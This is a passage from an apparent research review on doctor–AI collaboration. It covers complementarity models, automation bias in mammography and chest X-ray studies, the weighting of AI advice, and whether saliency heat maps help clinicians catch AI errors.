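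Switching helped in all seven data sets, but sticking helped in only three. Those were the only three where the pair beat both members and the only three where clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with, a pattern Vaccaro and colleagues also found in their meta-analysis. In the other four, Campagner and colleagues counted far more cases where clinicians held on to a wrong answer against good advice than cases where they gave up a right answer for bad advice (238 to 21 in the MRI data). These counts suggest that the main problem was underuse of the AI, perhaps because the clinicians had already committed themselves to an answer. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it.

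### How much a different kind of opinion is worth

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how much a second opinion helps when its errors partly overlap with those of the first. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. No one saw another's answer.

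In the model, each person or network gives every category a hidden score, which tends to be higher for the true category but also contains noise. Let s be a classifier's strength, meaning how far the true category stands out from the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between two classifiers' noise. The strength of the pair is

√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / (1 − ρ²)].

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. If every classifier has a strength of 1, two people have a combined strength of 1.08 at these correlations, and a person and a network have 1.20, so the network adds more than twice as much as a second person would. A network could be about a fifth weaker than a person and still be the better partner.

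Steyvers and colleagues counted a pair of one person and one network as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This happened only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the network were about equally accurate. The networks they tested are now old, and current models' errors may overlap with people's more or less than theirs did.

By this formula, a pair is never weaker than its better member, because the model combines the answers optimally. It has learned each party's reliability and their correlation from photographs with known answers. A doctor who sees a percentage on a screen has usually had no such training.

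### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that calibration alone guarantees very little. It is therefore not enough to justify trusting whichever party is more confident, which is a natural rule when there is no record of how the two parties' errors relate. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* lists calibration as the first requirement for teams of people and language models.

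The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which every error counts the same. Each party gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns the probabilities into an answer without data on how the parties' predictions and the outcomes vary together. Under these conditions, any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party must follow the same party essentially every time. Averaging, majority voting and trusting the more confident party can all do worse than the less accurate party.

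In a small example built by the method of the proof, each of 34 patients may have a disease, and the rule is to trust whichever member of the pair gives a probability further from 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Who is right alone | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | Doctor | Wrong |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | AI | Right |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% | Both | Right |
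| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | AI | Wrong |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% | Doctor | Right |
| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% | Both | Right |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 15 patients to whom the AI gives 80%, 12 are ill. Each party alone gets 29 patients right, but the rule gets only 28, because the AI's 80% no longer holds once the doctor's estimate is known. Whenever she gives 40% and the AI gives 80%, the patient is healthy. Records of past disagreements would show this pattern, and some systems use such records to decide which cases go to the AI and which go to a person.

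The proof leaves one exception. When a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, it is always right, so it can safely overrule the other. Even 95% confidence would not be enough for a guarantee. Based on this exception, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to stop obvious mistakes.

The theorem shows only that no fixed rule can guarantee complementarity in every setting, so a pair may still achieve it in some. It does not cover questions with more than two answers or other ways of scoring. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

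Byun and Wilder examine an in-between case, where a person knows how her estimates relate to the AI's but not exactly how good the AI is. If the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to hers, she can be sure of gaining by giving it a small weight, as long as its estimates track the truth to some minimum degree. If their errors tend to run in the same direction, she can be sure of gaining only if the AI is good enough, or her own judgment noisy enough, to make up for the overlap. They found that people's and language models' errors ran in the same direction in forecasting and social science data.

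### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap does further harm if the person doesn't notice it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean 83.1%. But if the AI has only reread the test result that alarmed the doctor, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes 83.1% is showing correlation neglect, which means treating related evidence as independent. In an experiment the paper cites, radiologists made this mistake with AI predictions.

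Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI who estimate a quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, written τ, measures how much each source reveals: τ₀ for general background knowledge, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The average squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

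The first part is the error she would have if the two sets of clues were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. A better AI shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second. The AI always reduces her error if λ is below one half, but a weak AI increases it if λ is above one half. The table uses λ = 2/3 and sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1.

| AI's precision, τ_A | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best |
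|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.506 | Person alone |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | AI alone |

The AI improves between the first two rows, but the assisted decision gets worse. The harm is slight here, but with an overlap of nine-tenths the assisted error would peak at about 0.54. With these settings, the pair never beats both of its members when the overlap is above three-quarters, however good the AI becomes.

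The model also implies that a good enough AI will do better alone than the pair, assuming the person never learns to allow for the overlap. Someone who allowed for it perfectly would always gain from the AI's opinion and never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AIs to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already knows. They have not yet measured the overlap in a real clinic.

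### Is complementarity too narrow a standard?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that even a pair that meets all these conditions may not deserve much confidence. Complementarity is relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together. An average gain can hide losses for some groups of patients. Researchers can establish complementarity only after the true answers are known, too late to help a doctor decide about her current patient, and it may disappear after a software update. The standard also leaves out how large the gain is and how much work it takes. The doctor who raised 900 right answers to 913 had to review 1,000 cases, so at a minute each, every additional right answer took about 77 minutes of her time.

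Ferrario and colleagues reply that complementarity should be treated as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, rather than as the goal. Other evidence includes validation on the relevant patients, staff training, monitoring and checks for unequal error rates. On this view complementarity isn't necessary, because a doctor who simply follows a perfect AI is working reliably even though no pair can beat that AI. They also propose subtracting the burden of the interaction from the gain in accuracy, with each institution deciding how to weigh one against the other.

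This addresses the criticism of narrowness, but it no longer gives a clear verdict. Ferrario and colleagues give no formula for weighing a loss of accuracy against better monitoring or training, so two hospitals with identical results could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the doctor's review. They accept that the weights will vary with the setting. They also advise regulators not to require complementarity by law, because developers would then aim for a narrow gain in accuracy and neglect the rest.

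## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong answer lowers the correction rate, and one who rejects its right answer raises the spoiling rate. An experiment needs both wrong and right advice to detect both errors, because people can follow too readily only when the advice is wrong and hold back too much only when it is right.

### Wrong marks and missing marks

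People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are harder to guard against because a radiologist can check a mark by looking again at one spot, but to check the absence of marks she has to read the whole image as if the software were not there.

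Commission errors occur in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. The usual explanation, which the article takes from the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, is that people who have an automated cue put less effort into finding other information and thinking about what they already have.

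In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far wrong suggestions could mislead radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with simulated suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

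| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to routine screening, though it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion in every third or fourth case have more reason to become suspicious than those who see one a month. A bigger problem is that every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 misleading cases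 the same radiologists would have graded correctly without one.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured readers' performance with and without AI in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with commercial software, while the researchers tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark. The median share of these cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers to 5 or 6. Practice can't explain the fall, because it should have improved the second reading.

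On these missed cancers, readers also made slightly fewer fixations, or pauses of the eye, at 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. The researchers take this as a sign that readers searched less. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, and some readers may have looked straight at a cancer but been reassured by the lack of a mark.

The result for false marks was the opposite of what automation bias would predict. On 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three marks, which had suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers. They may also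 have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The researchers acknowledge that the readers had little experience with AI and that the set contained few cases the software had correctly left unmarked (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had a more favorable result. Radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The two studies are compatible because concentrating on the marked areas saves effort and finds more cancers when the marks are in the right place, but makes cancers elsewhere easier to miss.

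### Physicians and pathologists

Training in the use of AI does not make people immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians had access to the model's real suggestions, while the other half had access to suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases.

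The physicians given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. As Sánchez notes, the trial cannot show whether the course gave any protection, because everyone had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given advice that was wrong half the time did worse than they would have with no advice.

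People may be no more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine than from another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both how far advice moves people and how often it misleads them. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI. In each round, they did half the images under time pressure. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one common type of DNA test.

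In 38 of the assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice from the AI. Another 29 switches went from wrong to right. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with the AI. An aid can thus make estimates more accurate on average while causing more harmful switches than helpful ones. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong.

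To measure how far people move, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and she settles on 30%, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, although moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence and made the errors from harmful switches larger, but it didn't make those switches more common.

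By that rule of thumb, the experts gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. But the AI was highly accurate on roughly half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so a weight near one half was too low for the accurate estimates and too high for the inaccurate ones.

### A better AI that did not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how professional radiologists weigh an AI's opinion against their own. The 227 participants assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and gave a probability for each possible abnormality. They saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an academic system called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays but could not use the history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs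 and laboratory results. The history can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough.

The researchers used three designs to deal with differences in skill, memory and practice. In the first, every radiologist worked under all four experimental conditions but never saw the same patient twice. In the second, they saw each patient under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, they read each case without the AI and then with it. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" meant agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

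The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Statistically combining its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have raised the AUROC to 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer, on average, to the experts' verdict. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

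This null average combined gains and losses. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when that probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the X-ray was clear.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

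log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the abnormality than among patients without it. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would calculate this ratio after allowing for what she already knew, and would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d). In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, and the AI then provides new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. She should raise her estimate to 80%, but with the estimated weights she would raise it only to 38%.

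Radiologists also showed correlation neglect, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have an abnormality, and the AI estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it. Taken alone, that estimate is evidence of the abnormality because it is above 15%. But the radiologist has already accounted for the shadow that raised the AI's estimate in her own estimate of 40%. If 30% of patients with this pair of estimates have the abnormality, she should lower hers to 30%. Instead, she counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate to 47%.

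The experiment's averages fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists with access to it gave higher estimates than those without it, whereas perfect updating would have lowered the estimates. Fear of liability, which the researchers also considered, can't be the full explanation. It might lead radiologists to revise only upwards, but they revised downwards when the AI was confident that nothing was there.

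Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who weighs her own evidence correctly and only underweights the AI's can never be worse off for seeing it, because she moves in the right direction but stops too soon. Double-counting the AI's evidence, however, can send her in the wrong direction. They estimate that this happened in 22.5% of radiologists' assessments, which became less accurate with the AI. In another 25.1%, radiologists moved in the right direction without overshooting, and their accuracy improved greatly. The remaining assessments became slightly less accurate, and the combined losses cancelled out the gain.

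The experiment tested an older AI on two broad types of abnormality, and the participants had no long period of feedback to learn how it behaved. But only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so they were not simply careless or hostile to it.

Individual radiologists varied widely, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI. Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 140 of the participants to see who benefited. As Agarwal and colleagues report, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who did. This can be consistent with the mammography experiment, where experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, because using advice well also requires accepting right advice. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied less on the AI in general, and people who do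 that will also reject more of its good advice.

### Overruling a correct alarm

In British breast screening, arbiters can stop an AI's false alarms from reaching patients, but they can also dismiss cancers it correctly flags. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres in London. Google's system replaced the second reader, and 22 specialists, working in pairs, decided the cases that needed arbitration. More than three years of follow-up showed which women had developed cancer.

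The AI recalled 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbiters overruled it on 2,307 of them, or 74%. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. Radiologists had originally found 13 of these cancers at the same screening. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round.

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the next-round cancers. After arbitration, only 9% and 8% were still flagged, compared with about 6% of each when both readers were human. Most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared when people reviewed its recalls. Overall, reading with AI was no worse than double reading by humans, and it saved an estimated 40% of reading time.

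It is harder to say how many of the 93 decisions were mistakes. About one in 26 of the overruled recalls was for a woman with cancer, so accepting them all would have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer. That would be worthwhile if, as in the earlier example, a recall did only a fiftieth as much harm as finding a cancer did good. But a recall does not always find the cancer. In 36 of the 84 women whose cancer the researchers could locate, the AI had marked the wrong place. Arbiters who saw nothing suspicious at those marks were right about the marks, even though the woman had cancer. In 24 other women, the AI had marked only the cancer.

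Information that the AI lacked may also have contributed to the errors. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms available, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI. Unlike the AI, the arbiters could compare images over time. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually reassuring, and the arbiters may have given this too much weight. Clinical history improved radiologists' estimates in the chest X-ray experiment, but information that the AI lacks can also give people a reason to reject its advice when it is right.

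*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The researchers randomly chose which first reading the radiologists saw and whether they knew its source. One author works for the company that makes the AI.

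After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when that reading came from the AI rather than a radiologist. They were especially good at removing the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more first readings when they knew the source (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't). But they dismissed 13 correct findings from the AI and, going by the published totals, none from the radiologists. Their greater scrutiny of the AI did not fully compensate for its false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

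These two studies complicate a recommendation from the eye-tracking research. Because readers seemed able to dismiss false marks, Taib and colleagues advise makers of AI to focus on missing fewer cancers. Lowering the threshold for a mark would do that, but it would also produce more false alarms, and people who dismiss false alarms for much of the day may dismiss some correct marks too. Extra marks also take time. In the eye-tracking study, the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

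### Why changing the level of trust is not enough

One person can make both errors because, when she disagrees with the AI and can't tell which of them is right, she will accept some good and some bad advice and reject the rest. In the knee MRI data collected by Campagner and colleagues, only the AI was right in 284 of the 1,548 judgments, and only the radiologist was right in 223. The table shows what would happen if the radiologists switched to the AI's answer at various rates when they disagreed with it, and kept every answer on which they agreed.

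| Switches when the AI is wrong | Switches when the AI is right | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 284 | 76.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 112 | 142 | 78.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 223 | 0 | 80.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 45 | 57 | 88.1% |

A general instruction to trust the AI more moves the radiologists from the first row towards the third, so they reject less good advice but follow more bad advice. Accuracy rises here only because the AI was better than the radiologists, and the same instruction would lower it with a weaker AI. A person who switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong can never do better than the more accurate of the two. That limit doesn't apply to the last row, where the radiologists switch more often when the AI is right.

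The real radiologists were closest to the first row. They mostly kept their own answers, and switched slightly more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

When people combine probabilities, more trust likewise corrects underweighting but makes double-counting worse. In the first chest X-ray example, a radiologist who gave full weight to both the AI's evidence and her own would correctly move to 80% instead of 38%. In the second, where she counts the shadow twice, full weight would take her to 62% instead of 47%, even further from the correct 30%.

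A person may also trust some parts of a tool's output more than others. The readers in the eye-tracking study seemed to rely too much on the absence of a mark while treating the marks with suspicion. Telling them to trust the software less might get them to search the unmarked parts of the breast again, but might also lead them to dismiss more correct marks. To be useful, an instruction would have to tell them when to be suspicious, for example by naming the kinds of cancer the software tends to miss.

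People can be more selective when they have a way to check the advice. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are often recognisably harmless, and 46% of those about tiny deposits. They removed only 21% of those about benign masses, which can look much like cancer. Explanations are attempts to make such checking easier or more likely, as are rules that require a person to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Feedback could also help readers learn which of the AI's marks deserve attention. Warren and colleagues suggest showing them the AI's predictions alongside the eventual cancer outcomes.

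## Do explanations and heat maps help people catch the AI's errors?

Explanations can give people a reason to distrust an AI's output, but they have not consistently improved clinicians' performance. A radiologist who sees only "pneumonia, 82%" beside a chest X-ray can check that figure only by reading the X-ray herself. Many developers therefore add an explanation, often a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output. If the colour falls on a label in the corner instead of on the lungs, she has a reason to distrust the 82%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

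### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A standard way to make these maps is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They designed it for convolutional networks, which run an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last layer of detectors produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears in each part of the image. One network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) has 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. Its input is 320 pixels wide, so each cell covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, which makes the heat map look blurry.

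To explain a pneumonia score, y, Grad-CAM first calculates gradients, which measure how much y would change if the value in a given cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of feature map k gives that map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_cells ∂y/∂A_k(cell),

where A_k(cell) is the map's value in that cell. The weight is positive if more of the pattern would raise the pneumonia score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

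heat map(cell) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(cell)).

The software stretches this grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

Suppose a network had only two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to cloudy patches, with values of 0, 4, 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.5. The second responds to clear lung, with values of 3, 0, 1 and 2 and a weight of −0.25. The weighted totals for the four cells are −0.75, 2, −0.25 and 0, so Grad-CAM colours only the second cell. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative totals because those regions probably belong to other categories, which makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, but on an X-ray it hides the areas that counted against pneumonia.

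The map shows where the network found evidence for pneumonia, but not what it detected there, why that pattern counts as evidence, or whether the patient has pneumonia. It also isn't a second opinion, because it spreads over the image the same evidence that the score sums up. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in networks with a common type of final layer, the cell totals, including the negative ones, add up to a fixed multiple of the score, apart from a constant.

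### Do the maps describe the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depended on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests, and Grad-CAM's maps did. Maps from two sharper-looking methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. This raised doubts about an earlier finding by Selvaraju and colleagues that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

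*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the case against the failed methods by showing that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation, one of those methods, passed when the test used specially built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. But passing shows only that the map depends on the network.

A more demanding test compares maps with radiologists' outlines. CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, includes such outlines for ten types of finding. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of findings for which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline. Its creators tested seven saliency methods, and all seven located findings less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but the gap between its accuracy and the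 radiologists' was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap with radiologists but not closed it. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, built a network that cuts each X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so its map shows exactly how much each square contributed. The network classified the ten types of finding about as well as a conventional one (AUROC 0.907 and 0.908). Its maps had a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the conventional network and 0.814 for radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues measured a higher hit rate for Grad-CAM, 0.575, with a different network and selection of findings, but radiologists reached 0.888 on the same findings. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.381.

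Some of this accuracy comes from anatomy rather than from anything in the individual image. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the highlighted region of each map, then moved it to the centre of the image, a random place or a shifted position. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met a loose standard of overlap every time, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on two to four of seven findings in one collection, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Three radiologists beat them on four to seven findings.

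Even a map that matches a radiologist's outline may misdescribe the model. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures only by reading a marker, because every X-ray with a fracture in its training data carried an "R" and every other one an "L". A map that highlighted the marker would explain the network perfectly but have a hit rate of zero, while one that coloured bones at random would sometimes hit the fracture. Qiu found a similar conflict in practice when combining a classifier's map with one from a network trained without diagnoses. The combined map overlapped more with radiologists' boxes, but it was the least faithful to the classifier of the three maps Qiu tested by covering parts of the image and measuring how the classifier's score changed.

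### Do the maps look different when the AI is wrong?

To catch errors, a reader needs a map that looks different when the AI is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues looked for such a difference in 25,554 X-rays from the hospital that had supplied their training images, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their two networks flagged were false alarms, so there was plenty to detect. For each map, they calculated

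enrichment = share of the map's total inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers.

An evenly spread map has an enrichment of 1, and a map concentrated on the chest has a higher value. If false alarms came from stray labels and image borders, their maps would have lower enrichment. The table shows how well enrichment separated the convolutional network's correct flags from its false alarms, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. "Confidence" is how far the network's score was above its threshold.

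| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and even there confidence was more useful. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence could have raised its AUROC by at most 0.011 at any site, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany errors, so the detector had learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, they were more likely to accompany correct flags.

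Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the results are weak because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a finding, and that evidence appears in the chest, as it does for a real finding. But enrichment is a crude measure that can't distinguish a map centred on the left lung from one centred on the right, a difference any radiologist would notice. The team also did not test readers. Their result is mainly evidence against the quickest use of a heat map, glancing to confirm that the colour is on the lungs.

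Heat maps also do little to help people catch missed findings if the software shows them only for findings it flags. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected under 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the hospital whose images it was trained on, because a threshold tuned on those images did not suit Stanford's. Its maps differed somewhat between missed findings and correct all-clears, but its confidence distinguished the two better.

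### What clinicians do with explanations

Even when a heat map exposes an AI's mistake, the clinician has to recognise it. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could do so. The Hospitalist reports that each participant saw nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and about half of the participants also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray. Some models were reasonably accurate, but others were deliberately biased. One, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps could show that a model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone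 density.

Without AI, clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, going by the range in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*. The maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. Inaccurate maps can't fully explain this, since a map that highlights bone density in a suspected case of pneumonia exposes the model's shortcut. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means, and many may not have known how to interpret colour on the bones.

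An experiment in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw global explanations, which compared the patient's X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds. The table shows the accuracy of the clinicians' final diagnoses in the two experiments.

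| Explanation | AI accurate or right | AI biased or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, none | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Respiratory failure, heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| Chest X-rays, boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Chest X-rays, typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians made better diagnoses with boxes than with typical examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, their diagnoses were slightly worse with boxes, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also agreed with the advice faster when shown boxes, whether it was right or wrong, although they did not rate boxes as clearly more useful.

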